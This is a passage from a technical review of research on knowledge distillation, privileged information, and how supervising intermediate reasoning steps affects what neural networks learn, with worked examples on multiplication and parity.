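| The relevant features | 98% | 89% | 97% |
| The relevant features, different for each example | 96% | 55% | 56% |

The paper prints the last figure as 0.56%, evidently a misprint for 56%.

In the clean-label simulation, the teacher's only input is a number proportional to the example's distance from the true boundary. Noise flips between 4% and 5% of the labels, so 95% or 96% is about the best accuracy possible. The gain is large because the teacher's score is a linear function of the distance, which is itself a linear function of the 50 features. Each soft label therefore gives the student an exact equation for its weights, and 200 equations are more than enough to find them. A hard label shows only which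 side of the boundary an example lies on, and it is sometimes wrong.

The same algebra explains the third simulation, in which the label depends on three of the 50 features and the teacher has only those three. Only one set of student weights satisfies all the equations, and it gives the other 47 features a weight of zero. Distillation thus changed how the student reaches its answer by steering it toward the inputs that matter.

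Lopez-Paz and colleagues measured only accuracy, but the weights of such a simple student can be estimated from it. With normally distributed features, a linear rule whose weights point θ degrees away from the true weights gets a fraction θ/180 of the examples wrong. The plain student's accuracy of 89% therefore corresponds to an angle of about 20 degrees, and the distilled student's 97% to about 5 degrees, so the irrelevant features account for at most about 11% of the plain student's squared weights and at most about 1% of the distilled student's. The same inference doesn't work for deep networks, which can reach the same answers in different ways.

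In the clean-feature simulation, the student's features are the teacher's plus an equal amount of random noise, and the label depends on the clean version. Lopez-Paz and colleagues call the student's rise in accuracy from 68% to 70% statistically insignificant. They argue that because the clean features are independent of the noise, the teacher has no information that would help the student remove it. No student could have come near the teacher's 90%, since even the ideal rule for the noisy features is right only 75% of the time.

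This explanation doesn't fully account for the remaining gap between 70% and 75%. By the same geometry, the student would score about 73% if it applied the teacher's weights directly to the noisy features. But distillation transfers the teacher's probabilities, which are computed from clean features the student can't see, and the student has to estimate the weights from those probabilities.

In the fourth simulation, three features again determine the label, but they are chosen at random for each example. Lopez-Paz and colleagues point out that the rule is linear in x* but not in x, so the student can't represent it. They add that distillation at least did no harm. But a more flexible student would hardly have done better, because nothing in x indicates which three features matter.

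They compare this case to bounding boxes, rectangles that mark an object in a photograph. The comparison is imperfect, since the photograph already shows where the object is, and a sufficiently flexible student might learn to find it. The steps of a worked solution can also be derived from the problem. In 12 × 34, the two numbers determine the partial products 48 and 360, so a student with enough capacity could match the teacher's answers, although it would not have to compute those products.

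### The causal argument

Lopez-Paz and colleagues also give a causal account of what a teacher can transfer. They assume that the distribution of a cause is often independent of the mechanism that turns it into an effect. In a causal learning problem, the features cause the label, as when two factors determine a product. Knowing which factors are common would then reveal nothing about how to multiply. In an anticausal problem, the label causes the features, as when a disease causes symptoms. The distribution of symptoms can then reveal something about the disease, for instance when patients' symptoms form distinct clusters.

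So privileged information that describes only the distribution of x should help only in anticausal problems. To help in a causal problem, it has to add information about how y depends on x. Lopez-Paz and colleagues treat all four simulations as causal problems. In the first and third, the teacher has information about the rule connecting the features to the label, and distillation helps. In the second, by their account, the teacher has no such information, and distillation doesn't help. The fourth shows that having this information isn't sufficient, because the student must also be able to use it.

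The second simulation fits this scheme loosely. In it, the clean features cause both the label and the student's noisy features, so the student's features don't cause the label. The argument applies better to multiplication, where a worked solution contains information about how the answer follows from the problem. But the argument is about the information the teacher has, and in generalized distillation the student receives only the part that the teacher's probabilities convey.

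### Whether the privileged information produces the gains

Provodin and colleagues repeated the original experiments with more data and longer training, and most of the gains disappeared. In the clean-label simulation with 200 examples, the distilled student scored 95% and the plain one 87%. The plain student reached 92% with 500 examples, 94% with 1,000 and 95% with 2,000, while the distilled student stayed at 95%. In the relevant-feature simulation, the distilled student led by 12 percentage points with 200 examples but had no lead with 5,000.

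These results agree with the bound, under which distillation can help most when data are scarce. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Lopez-Paz and colleagues had noted that the benefit shrank with more data. The teacher had images of 28 × 28 pixels and the student had the same images reduced to 7 × 7, with 300 or 500 training examples. Provodin and colleagues found that the original training had stopped after 50 passes through the data. The distilled student was ahead at that point, but its lead soon disappeared when all the models continued to train. The comparison also left out the teacher's own 50 passes, so the distilled student had required twice as much training.

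Another experiment, on predicting the forces in a robot arm's joints, had a flaw in its code. The code divided the teacher's numerical outputs by the temperature, so a higher temperature pushed the targets toward zero. When Provodin and colleagues replaced the teacher with one that always output zero, the student performed best.

Some of the reported gains may come from additional labeled examples. In one of the original experiments, the teacher trained on 300 labeled photographs, then produced soft labels for all 50,000 in the collection. A student that had noisy copies of the photographs benefited from the 50,000 soft labels, but not from soft labels for the 300 alone. Provodin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about a theoretical analysis of linear models with independent privileged features. They show that distillation slightly increases the variance of the student's estimates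 when there are no extra unlabeled examples.

They also examined TRAM ("transfer and marginalize"), a method that Collier and colleagues introduced in 2022. TRAM trains a network with one shared body and two output heads. The body trains together with the first head, which receives the privileged information. The second head then learns to answer from the body's features alone, and only this head is used after training. In theory, the first head can use the privileged information to account for unreliable labels, so that the body learns cleaner features.

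Provodin and colleagues tested TRAM on a sine curve with 30% of its labels replaced by random numbers. The privileged information marked which labels were random, but TRAM performed just as well when they replaced these markers with zeros. With enough training, TRAM and an ordinary network both learned the same flattened curve, an average over the good and the random labels. TRAM learned faster, but they attribute this to its architecture, since the privileged information made no difference.

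Finally, they compared the methods on four real datasets. In the table, the scores for the first two datasets measure how well a model ranks cases, from 0 for guessing to 100 for a perfect ranking. The scores for the other two are percentages of correct answers.

| Dataset | Privileged information | No privileged information | Generalized distillation | TRAM | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat purchases in an online shop | Clicks and additions to the cart | 63.1 | 62.9 | 62.9 | 73.2 |
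| Heart disease | Age, income and similar data | 61.6 | 61.1 | 61.6 | 67.4 |
| Hazardous asteroids | Some of the recorded properties | 90.3 | 90.3 | 90.3 | 91.4 |
| Smoking and drinking | Some of the medical data | 69.1 | 69.1 | 66.5 | 73.1 |

The teachers did better in every case, so the privileged information helped the models that had it, but the students gained none of this advantage.

Provodin and colleagues conclude that existing methods fail to transfer knowledge from privileged information in realistic conditions, with moderate to large datasets and well-trained models. They say their findings don't rule out such transfer, and they accept that it helps in stylized problems with little data. Their criticism of the theory covers only the analyses they discuss.

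The choice of datasets limits the conclusion further. The three with reported sizes have between about 90,000 and 900,000 records, far too many for the bound to predict much help. The ordinary inputs also don't determine whether a customer will click or what a patient earns, so the student was in much the same position as in the clean-feature simulation. A worked solution is a different kind of privileged information because it follows entirely from the problem, and none of the four datasets tests that kind.

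Later experiments confirm that soft labels can help a great deal when data are scarce, although the teachers' advantage was more training data rather than privileged information about each example. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) trained teachers on a full dataset and students of the same design on a fraction of it. With a tenth of CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 classes, distillation raised students' accuracy from 35% to 61%. With the full dataset, it added only 2 points. Spreading a little probability evenly over the wrong classes added less than 1 point at every dataset size, so the gain depended on the teacher's particular probabilities.

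### How closely students match their teachers

A student can become more accurate without becoming more like its teacher. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) separates accuracy on new data from fidelity, which is how closely the student reproduces the teacher's predictions. The paper measures fidelity mainly by agreement, the share of new examples for which both models rank the same class first.

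On an easy task, distillation can train a student to copy its teacher closely. Given enough examples, a small network that classified handwritten digits agreed with a teacher of the same architecture on over 99% of test images. On CIFAR-100, a larger network and its teacher, which also shared an architecture, agreed on less than 80%, even after Stanton and colleagues added thousands of synthetic images. With few added images, the student was more accurate than its teacher, so it could not have copied the teacher exactly.

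When the teacher was a group of five networks, the best of many training recipes reached 86% agreement between student and teacher. Stanton and colleagues found that students of a different, independently trained teacher often agreed with the first teacher nearly as well as its own students did. Much of the agreement therefore arises because both models are often right, rather than from imitation.

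Stanton and colleagues found that the mismatch came mainly from optimization, the search for good weights during training. Lack of capacity can't explain it, since a student with the teacher's architecture could in principle copy the teacher's weights. With heavily altered training images, agreement fell to about 60% even on the images used for distillation. In a simpler experiment with a smaller network, agreement on the training images was 79% after 300 passes through the data and only 83% after 5,000. When they started the student's weights at least 37.5% of the way from random values to the teacher's final weights, agreement reached nearly 100%. At 25% or less, training settled on a different and worse solution.

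Training on a teacher's probabilities therefore leads the student to one of many possible solutions, usually not the teacher's own. This limits how much a better teacher can improve the student's internal process.

Lanzillotta and colleagues revised part of this account by varying the amount of data. They found that higher fidelity was associated with larger gains from distillation across datasets and sample sizes, although fidelity never reached 100%. The relation appears weaker for language models. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) measures how closely students' written responses resemble their teachers' on mathematical reasoning and instruction following. Responses were more similar after distillation than after ordinary fine-tuning, but the similarity did not correlate with the students' performance to a statistically significant degree.

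### Similar representations and different computations

Matching outputs can also make hidden states more similar. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure of this similarity, compares how two networks arrange the same inputs relative to one another. It equals 1 when the arrangements are the same up to rotation and scale. Lanzillotta and colleagues found that image classifiers trained only on a teacher's outputs had a higher CKA with that teacher than students trained on labels did, especially with little data. Distilled students with different random starting weights also resembled one another more. For language models, however, the distilled student's features were often less similar to the teacher's than those of a student trained on ordinary text.

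A high CKA is weak evidence that two networks do the same thing. In one experiment by Stanton and colleagues, students had CKA values between 0.89 and 0.94 with their teachers at three stages of the network, yet disagreed with them on 23% of test images.

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026) examined which combinations of input words affect a model's output. In the phrase "a green hand", for example, "green" and "hand" together mean "beginner", which neither word means alone. The researchers masked every subset of the words in an instruction and calculated how much each combination contributed to the probability of the correct response. Then they compared the strongest 10% of combinations in the teacher and the student.

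Before distillation, the teacher's and student's most important combinations overlapped by 20% to 22% in three pairs of models. After distillation with six different methods, the overlap ranged from 21% to 32%. Two random selections would overlap by 10%, so teacher and student already had something in common, and distillation usually increased it slightly. But at least two thirds of the student's most important combinations were still absent from the teacher's. The measure uses only inputs and outputs, so it shows that the two models' answers depend on different combinations but not whether their internal mechanisms differ.

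In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) compared the internal workings of GPT-2, an early language model with 12 layers, and its six-layer distilled version, DistilGPT2. The task was to continue a series of numbers scattered through a text, as in "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2". For each model, they identified the components that the task depends on, then replaced the activity of single components with averages from corrupted texts to see how far performance fell.

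Both models had attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) for detecting the numbers, carrying them to the end of the text and finding the successor. The student had therefore reproduced the broad outline of the teacher's method, but it had merged the work of two of the teacher's layers into one and lacked a head for tracking earlier numbers. It also depended far more on each remaining part. Disabling the number-detecting head reduced the preference for the correct answer by 33% in the teacher and 88% in the student, and disabling the successor head reduced it by 35% and 78%. Haskins and Adams attribute this fragility to the student's smaller size, so it isn't clearly an effect of imitation.

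They also found that a small gap in performance did not imply similar internals. On the number task, BERT and its distilled version were closer in performance than the two GPT-2 models, but scored lower on a measure of how well their important components correspond (0.89 against 0.95). The absolute scores mean little, since GPT-2 and the distilled BERT scored 0.77 even though they are not teacher and student.

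Ordinary distillation compares only the final probabilities. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) describes later methods that add loss terms for hidden states, attention patterns or the relations among examples. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) trains the student to imitate the components that carry out a task in the teacher. Students trained this way performed the task with mechanisms closer to the teacher's and outperformed students distilled from outputs alone.

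## Learning theory: when seeing the steps makes the answer easier to learn

Generalized distillation gives the student probabilities for the final answer but not the steps. A more direct method includes the steps in every training example and requires the student to produce them. *CoT Information* (Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty, 2025) analyzes how many fewer examples a student then needs to get the answers right.

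In this model, a hypothesis is a function h that turns each input x into an answer y and a sequence of steps z. For the input 12 × 34, the true function h* returns the answer 408 and the steps 48 and 360. The learner picks, from a set of candidates, any hypothesis that reproduces the answer and steps of every training example. At test time, only wrong answers count as errors.

### What one example can rule out

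Suppose a wrong hypothesis gives the right answer on 99% of inputs, but gives both the right answer and the right steps on only 50%. If the training examples contain only answers, the hypothesis fits each one with probability 0.99, and it takes about 690 examples to reduce the chance that it fits them all to one in a thousand. If the examples also contain the steps, that chance halves with each example, so ten examples are enough.

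Altabaa and colleagues express this difference as the CoT information (CoT stands for chain of thought) between the true hypothesis and a wrong one:

I(h*, h) = −ln P(h and h* agree on both the answer and the steps)

In the example, each training example provides about 70 times as much information with steps (−ln 0.5 = 0.69) as without them (−ln 0.99 = 0.01). For a whole set of hypotheses, I(ε) is the smallest value of I(h*, h) among those that give the wrong answer on more than a fraction ε of inputs, so it describes the bad hypothesis that is hardest to detect.

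The number of examples needed follows in two steps. A particular bad hypothesis survives m examples with probability at most e^(−m·I(ε)). If the set contains |H| hypotheses, the probability that any bad one survives is at most |H| times as large. To keep that probability below δ, it is enough to have

m = (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / I(ε)

Training on answers alone gives the same formula with approximately ε in place of I(ε). Training on the steps therefore reduces the number of examples needed from order d/ε to order d/I(ε), where d measures the size of the hypothesis set (here ln |H|). In the case above, with a million hypotheses and δ = 1%, the learner would need 27 training examples with steps and about 1,830 without, provided no other bad hypothesis is harder to rule out. For infinite sets, a VC dimension replaces ln |H|, and the bound gains a logarithmic factor.

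Altabaa and colleagues also prove a lower bound. With fewer than ln(1/δ)/I(ε) examples, there is a probability of at least δ that some hypothesis with an error rate of at least ε fits all the data. In this analysis, the learning rate is already fast, and seeing the steps increases how much each example contributes. In the theory of privileged information, by contrast, a good teacher can turn a slow learning rate into a fast one.

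### When steps are informative

I(ε) is never smaller than ε, so as long as the hypothesis set contains the true function, steps cannot make this guarantee worse, though they may not improve it. If the set pairs every way of writing steps with every way of answering, a hypothesis can get all the steps right and still answer wrongly, and the steps provide no information about the answers. At the other extreme, if a single trace identifies the whole function, one example is enough.

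The first of these cases matters for large neural networks because a flexible network might learn to write the steps and find the answer by separate computations. The theory guarantees a benefit only to the extent that hypotheses with wrong answers also produce wrong steps, which need not hold for such a network.

Altabaa and colleagues tested their predictions on two small hypothesis sets. One consisted of finite automata, simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time, move between a few internal states and then accept or reject it. The steps were the states the machine visited. For strings of ten symbols, the theory predicted that seeing the steps would reduce the number of examples needed about 600-fold, and the reduction in simulations was between 100-fold and 1,000-fold. Most of this benefit came from the first part of the state sequence. In the other set, each new bit depended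 on a weighted sum of the previous eight, and the answer was the 16th new bit. The predicted improvement was sixfold, and the observed improvement was about fivefold.

The benefit can also grow with the number of steps. In *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) study a model of text generation, proposed by Joshi and colleagues in 2025, in which one fixed rule produces every token from the text so far. If the learner sees only the last token, the number of examples it needs can grow in proportion to the number of steps, or at almost any slower rate, depending on the set of candidate rules. If it sees the whole trace and the set of rules has finite VC dimension, the number of examples needed has an upper bound that doesn't depend on the number of steps. A longer trace doesn't raise this bound because the same rule produces the additional tokens.

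Training on intermediate steps can do harm when none of the learner's hypotheses can reproduce them. Altabaa and colleagues describe a case where every hypothesis gets every trace wrong, even though one of them gets every answer right. If training counts an example as correct only when both the trace and the answer match, all the hypotheses score equally badly. The learner may then pick any of them, so it would do better to ignore the steps. This could happen if people wrote the training traces and took shortcuts that the learner's hypotheses don't allow.

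### Why step data cannot identify a mechanism

In this theory, a hypothesis consists of the steps and answer it assigns to each input, so two networks that agree on both are the same hypothesis, however differently they compute. The summing and reciting models from the first section are the same hypothesis if they write the same text for every problem. The CoT information between them is then −ln 1 = 0, so no number of examples can distinguish them. Altabaa and colleagues mention transformers as one way to implement such a hypothesis, but add that implementation details "are not important for our theoretical treatment".

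Step data can still rule out some mechanisms. To compute 12 × 34, a model can split 12 and write 340 + 68, or split 34 and write 48 + 360. Both methods give the same answers, so only the written steps can distinguish them, and a single trace is enough. Training on steps also rules out any mechanism that can't produce the required steps across the range of training problems. It doesn't rule out mechanisms that write the correct steps without using them to reach the answer.

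The same holds under the stricter test in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) and *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026), where the learner fails if it gets any token in the trace wrong.

In Hanneke and colleagues' setting, the next-token rule assigns a token to every possible string, but correct traces contain its outputs only for strings that the rule itself produces. They never include edited strings such as "12 × 34 = 58 + 360 =", which tests of faithful reasoning use. A model can therefore fit correct traces perfectly and continue this string with either 418, the sum as written, or 408, the correct product. Training on edited traces would determine what the model writes after an edit, but networks that agree on those strings too could still compute the result in different ways.

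Altabaa and colleagues' analysis leaves out the network's architecture and the training procedure, which could favor one of the remaining mechanisms. Their simulations used no neural networks and instead picked at random from a list of all the hypotheses consistent with the data. Making such a list is impossible for a network with billions of weights.

### Tasks that gradient descent can't learn from answers

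Networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that most reduces the loss. This can fail even when the data contain enough information.

Gülçehre and Bengio (2016), in *Knowledge Matters*, gave an early example. Each image in their task contained three simple shapes, rotated and scaled at random, and the network had to decide whether all three were of the same type. Every standard learning method they tried performed at chance when trained only on the yes-or-no answers. They then split the network in two, trained the first part to name the shape at each location, and trained the second part to answer from the first part's output. This network learned the task, and they concluded that the original difficulty was probably in optimization.

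Later work overcame this difficulty. Ramapuram and Webb (2018), in *A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning*, trained an ordinary network on the answers alone and reached 1% error with the same 80,000 images, compared with 6.7% for the best earlier network with intermediate targets. Their network had 98.5% fewer parameters, but they used newer training techniques, including batch normalization and the Adam optimizer. Even a reproduction of the original network made some progress after more than 1,000 passes through the data. When training on answers alone fails, the failure may therefore reflect only the limits of current methods.

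Parity offers stronger evidence because the failure has been proved. The input is a string of d random bits, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of k of them. The learner doesn't know which k bits matter. Even a learner that has found 31 of 32 relevant bits can only guess the answer.

Gradient descent can find the relevant bits only if the gradient depends on which bits they are. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) builds on an earlier theorem by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues that limits this dependence. Any two different parity functions are uncorrelated over random inputs, so the variance of the gradient across the possible targets is at most F²/N, where F bounds the size of the model's gradients and N is the number of possible targets. With 64 bits, 32 of them relevant, N is about 1.8 × 10¹⁸. The part of the gradient that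 depends on the target is then typically less than a billionth of F, small enough to be lost in the rounding errors of 32-bit arithmetic.

Kim and Suzuki extend the result to finite datasets, where the guarantee is weaker because random samples create small accidental correlations between parity functions. Their proof also allows for the worst possible small errors in the gradient.

### How intermediate targets make parity learnable

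Intermediate targets break parity into products of two values. With 32 relevant bits, the first 16 steps multiply pairs of bits, the next 8 multiply pairs of those results, and so on up to the final product. A learner can find the right pair for each step separately. The correct pair's product matches the target on every training example, while a wrong pair's product matches only about half the time, so the gradient now points clearly to the right positions.

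*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) proved the first positive result of this kind. It showed that a simple recurrent network learns parity in a polynomial number of updates if training supplies the intermediate products. Training used teacher forcing, which gives the network the correct earlier steps while it learns each later one. At test time the network relies on its own steps, so mistakes can accumulate. But the probability of a wrong answer is at most the sum of the error rates of the individual steps. With 31 steps and an error rate of 0.1% on each, it is at most 3.1%.

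Wies and colleagues extended the result to every function computable in polynomial time, given sufficiently detailed steps. They also showed, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn some of these functions from answers alone. So for some tasks, unlike the one with three shapes, better training methods will not remove the need for steps.

Kim and Suzuki proved a similar result for a one-layer transformer. With teacher forcing and somewhat more than d² examples, a single gradient update is enough. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) shows that one update is also enough for a transformer to learn all the steps of parity by reinforcement learning when each step has its own reward.

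Kim and Suzuki trained four versions of the transformer to learn a parity of 32 out of 64 bits from 100,000 examples. The version trained on answers alone stopped improving almost immediately and gave outputs near zero, halfway between the two possible answers. The version trained with teacher forcing solved the task, as did one that generated its own steps in training and blocked later steps until the earlier ones had become informative. The fourth version also generated its own steps and had targets for them, but it didn't block later steps. Its average error on the steps fell considerably, but its final answers never became better than chance, because the last product is useless until all the earlier levels are right.

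Step supervision also does determine the mechanism in these parity networks, though the architecture helps a great deal. In Kim and Suzuki's transformer, a fixed function turns the average of two selected values into their product, and attention depends only on position. Training can change only which earlier positions each step uses, a restriction that ordinary language models don't have. Once every step uses the correct pair, the answer has to depend on the intermediate products, and flipping one of them would flip the answer.

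The steps don't have to remain visible. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, prove that a transformer can learn to compute parity in its hidden states, without writing any steps, if training removes the written steps in stages. For 32 relevant bits the network has five layers and training has five stages:

1. The input contains all the steps, and the first layer learns to multiply the correct pairs.
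2. Zeros replace the 16 products of the first level. The second layer has to take them from the first layer's hidden states instead.
3. Each later stage blanks another level of products and trains the next layer, until only the final answer remains as a target.

The finished network produces the answer in a single forward pass, and the number of examples it needs is still polynomial in the input length. Experiments by Huang and colleagues confirmed that deeper layers gradually took over the removed steps. The design again matches the task closely, since the product function is fixed, the attention mask follows the levels of the calculation, and training at each stage reads from the layer that should hold the next result. The theorem therefore proves that written steps can guide a network toward a multi-step internal mechanism, but not that an unrestricted network would learn the same one.

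### Whether a score for each step adds information

The parity results seem to conflict with a theorem in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025). According to the theorem, under a condition on the data, reinforcement learning from outcome supervision is statistically no harder than from process supervision, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps. The theorem compares a dataset of written solutions in which every step has its own reward with one in which each solution has only the sum of its step rewards.

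The proof converts the second dataset into the first. It fits a reward for every possible step so that the fitted rewards of each solution add up as closely as possible to the recorded total. An algorithm designed for step rewards can then use the fitted ones. For any policy, meaning any way of choosing the next step, the fitted rewards predict the expected total with an error of at most order

H^(3/2) · √(C · ln(|R|/δ) / n)

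Here H is the number of steps, n the number of scored solutions, |R| the number of candidate reward functions, and C a measure of coverage. To keep the error constant, n has to grow in proportion to H³, so by this bound, twice as many steps require eight times as many scored solutions.

Coverage is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes a given step in a given situation and how often the data contain it. Suppose each of 20 steps offers two options, the data contain both equally often, and the new policy always takes the first. If earlier choices don't affect the situation, this ratio is 2. A cruder analysis that compared whole solutions would give a ratio of 2²⁰, or about a million. Jia and colleagues' main technical result is that the smaller ratio is enough even when the data contain only totals.

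This advantage shrinks for language models if the situation is defined as the whole text so far. That text includes every earlier choice, so the ratio for the last step equals the ratio for the entire solution. Standard guarantees for step rewards use the same ratio, so they weaken equally. The comparison between the two kinds of supervision still holds, but both then need far more data.

The fitted rewards also may not identify which step was wrong. If a wrong step always follows the same earlier step in the data, you can't tell from the totals which of the two lowered the score. The theorem guarantees only that the fitted rewards predict a policy's expected total.

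Jia and colleagues' theorem is compatible with the parity results for two reasons. The first is that it concerns the number of examples needed, not the computation needed to learn from them. Even without steps, each parity example gives an equation about which bits are relevant, and Gaussian elimination can solve these equations. For 64 bits, it needs somewhat more than 64 examples, while Kim and Suzuki's transformer failed with 100,000. Gaussian elimination combines individual examples, but the gradients in Kim and Suzuki's theorem average over all the examples, which loses this information. Kim and Suzuki note that stochastic gradient descent, which uses a few examples at a time, can in principle solve parity in polynomial time with a suitable network. For Wies and colleagues' cryptographic tasks, no efficient method exists, although a learner with unlimited computing power could still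 work out the function from the answers.

The other reason is that the learner lacks different information in the two comparisons. In the parity experiments and in Altabaa and colleagues' model, a learner without step supervision sees no steps at all. In Jia and colleagues' setting, both datasets contain every written step, and outcome supervision omits only the score for each step. A 600-fold benefit from seeing the steps is therefore consistent with a modest benefit from scoring each of them.

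Jia and colleagues conclude that if process supervision works better in practice, the cause is probably the algorithms and not a lack of information in the outcomes. Results on learning from outcome rewards fit this view. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) studies a task in which a transformer receives the links of two separate chains and a starting point, and must name the end of the chain that contains the starting point. Rewarding only the final token can provably lead the transformer to follow the chain link by link, but only if the training problems are suitable.

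## Supervising hidden states: when steps become part of the computation

The parity proofs in the previous section rely on networks whose design already matches the task. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, worked with a more ordinary network, a transformer with two layers and four attention heads in each. Its task was to multiply two four-digit numbers and write only the answer. They trained it from scratch in three ways:

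- Training on answers alone got about 1% of products right.
- Training on written steps, which gradually disappeared from the examples, got 100%.
- Training on answers, with an added loss on the hidden states, got 99%.

The answer-only model got 81% of individual digits right but almost never got a whole product right. Longer training didn't help, and neither did using a 12-layer network. Bai and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a model with two billion parameters reached 95%, so the failure may not occur at every scale.

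### A running sum for each digit

Number the digits of the two factors from the right, as a₀, a₁, … and b₀, b₁, …. The model writes its answer in the same order, units first. Each answer digit cₖ follows from the products in its column and the carry rₖ₋₁ from the column before:

sₖ = Σ aᵢbⱼ over all i + j = k

ĉₖ = sₖ + rₖ₋₁

cₖ = ĉₖ mod 10, and rₖ = ⌊ĉₖ / 10⌋

The quantity ĉₖ is the running sum. Its last digit is the answer digit, and the rest is the next carry. For 12 × 34 the calculation goes as follows:

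| Column | Products | Carry in | Running sum | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 2 × 4 = 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Tens | 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

These steps differ from the partial products used so far in this report, since neither 48 nor 360 appears among them.

In a four-digit problem, the fourth digit from the right already depends on ten products. The answer-only model quickly learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one, and later learned the third from the right. It never learned the four digits in between.

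The added loss asks two attention heads in the second layer to make the running sum readable. At each answer position i, a linear read-out multiplies the output of head h by a list of weights, w_h, to give a single number zᵢʰ. Training penalizes its distance from the true running sum:

L_aux = ½ Σₕ ⅛ Σᵢ (zᵢʰ − ĉᵢ)²

L = L_LM + λ L_aux

L_LM is the usual loss on the written answer, and λ sets the weight of the added loss. For 12 × 34, the targets would be 8, 10 and 4. The network never receives the read-outs as input, so it could in principle satisfy this loss while computing its answers another way. But a head can only make the running sum readable if it gathers information about all the digits involved, which the answer-only model had failed to do.

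Gradual removal sets no training target for the hidden states. In the format that Bai and colleagues use, the steps for 12 × 34 are "48 + 360 (408)", followed by the answer. With each pass through the data, training deletes eight more tokens from the left of the steps. Once "48" is gone but "(408)" remains, the model has to compute the missing product in its hidden states to write the sum. After 13 passes, the model had learned to write the answer directly after the problem. Huang and colleagues' parity theorem describes a similar process, but for a network with a built-in product function.

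### What changed inside the network

To compare the gradual-removal model with the answer-only model, Bai and colleagues first swapped single digits in the problem and measured how the scores for each answer digit changed. In the gradual-removal model, the answer digits responded to the problem digits they should depend on, while the middle answer digits in the answer-only model lacked some of these dependencies. A linear probe also recovered the running sum from the second layer with much smaller errors in the gradual-removal model.

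Its attention patterns suggest how it does the calculation. At each position after both numbers have appeared, a first-layer head attends to one digit from each number. The hidden state there holds information about that pair, and second-layer heads retrieve it when the model writes the answer. For the hundreds digit, they attend to positions that hold the pairs a₂b₀, a₁b₁ and a₀b₂, and to one that holds the pairs for the carry. Bai and colleagues describe this as a tree that stores and retrieves partial products. More exactly, a first-layer head's output is a weighted average of the vectors for two digits, which identifies the pair, but a later part of the network still has to compute the product.

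The gradual-removal model also represents digits in a regular way. In its final hidden states, one direction separates even digits from odd ones, and two others arrange each group of five as a pentagon. Six simple wave functions (a Fourier basis) account for 99% of the variation across digits in these states, and for 84% in the vectors that represent the digits at the input. Six such functions would account for about 56% of the variation in ten random numbers, so the 84% is less impressive than it looks. The answer-only model's final states show no obvious pattern.

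This is good evidence that step supervision changed the mechanism. The successful models multiply reliably, which they couldn't do if they computed the middle digits of the product without using all the input digits those depend on. The evidence that the network uses the running sum, or the stored pairs, as steps is weaker. Bai and colleagues call their reverse-engineering partial, and they didn't patch the hidden states. A patching test could replace the state that stores 2 × 3 in the run on 12 × 34 with one that stores 2 × 5 from a run on 12 × 53. The tens column would then add up to 10 + 4 = 14. If the model uses the stored product, it should write a 4 in the tens place, where neither correct answer (408 or 636) has one.

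The model with the added loss has a similar tree of attention, but one of its second-layer heads also attends to all the necessary digits at once. Judging only by attention patterns, the two kinds of step supervision led to similar but not identical mechanisms. Bai and colleagues tested both models only on four-digit factors, so the models' accuracy on longer numbers is unknown. In the addition experiment from the first section, a readable last digit did not prevent failure on longer numbers.

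Models can also learn internal steps without step supervision. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained a 12-layer transformer on the answers to short chains of equations, such as "a = 1 + 2, b = 3 − a, c = b + 5", using arithmetic modulo 23. When the equations came in order, the model solved all problems of up to five steps, 99% of those with six and nearly 90% of those with seven. Activation patching showed that the model computed each result at the end of its equation, then passed it to the next equation in deeper layers.

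When Lin and colleagues shuffled the equations, accuracy dropped sharply. The model then tended to chain the numbers together directly, which works for additions in any order but fails when a problem subtracts a variable, as in "3 − a". The ordered equations had partly substituted for step supervision by presenting the steps one at a time, in the order the model needed them.

### Reasoning with hidden states in place of text

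Once the written steps have been gradually removed, the model must do all its steps before each answer token within the layers of a single pass. In latent chain-of-thought, the model feeds a hidden state back in as its next input instead of a written token, so it can carry out a series of steps without writing them down.

*What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Chen, Leong and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training such models, using GPT-2 and about 385,000 grade-school mathematics problems with written steps. One method trained the latent states only through the final answer. Another replaced the written steps with latent states one at a time, so that each new latent state had to help predict the steps still in the text. The paper also combined each method with a loss that required a separate decoder to reconstruct each step's text from its latent state.

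| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answers only, no latent states | 18.7% |
| Latent states, answers only | 18.3% |
| Latent states, answers only, plus reconstruction of each step | 18.2% |
| Latent states that gradually replace written steps | 31.2% |
| Gradual replacement plus reconstruction | 34.9% |
| Gradual replacement plus reconstruction, two latent states per step | 39.1% |
| Written steps | 43.1% |

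The third row is the most relevant because each latent state had its own step as a target, yet accuracy did not improve. Chen and colleagues conclude that making a step recoverable "does not guarantee causal utilization". In their account, the model stores enough in each state for the decoder to recover the step, but the answer bypasses most of these states. Their evidence is that the gradients of the training loss were concentrated on the first latent state and weak at the later ones.

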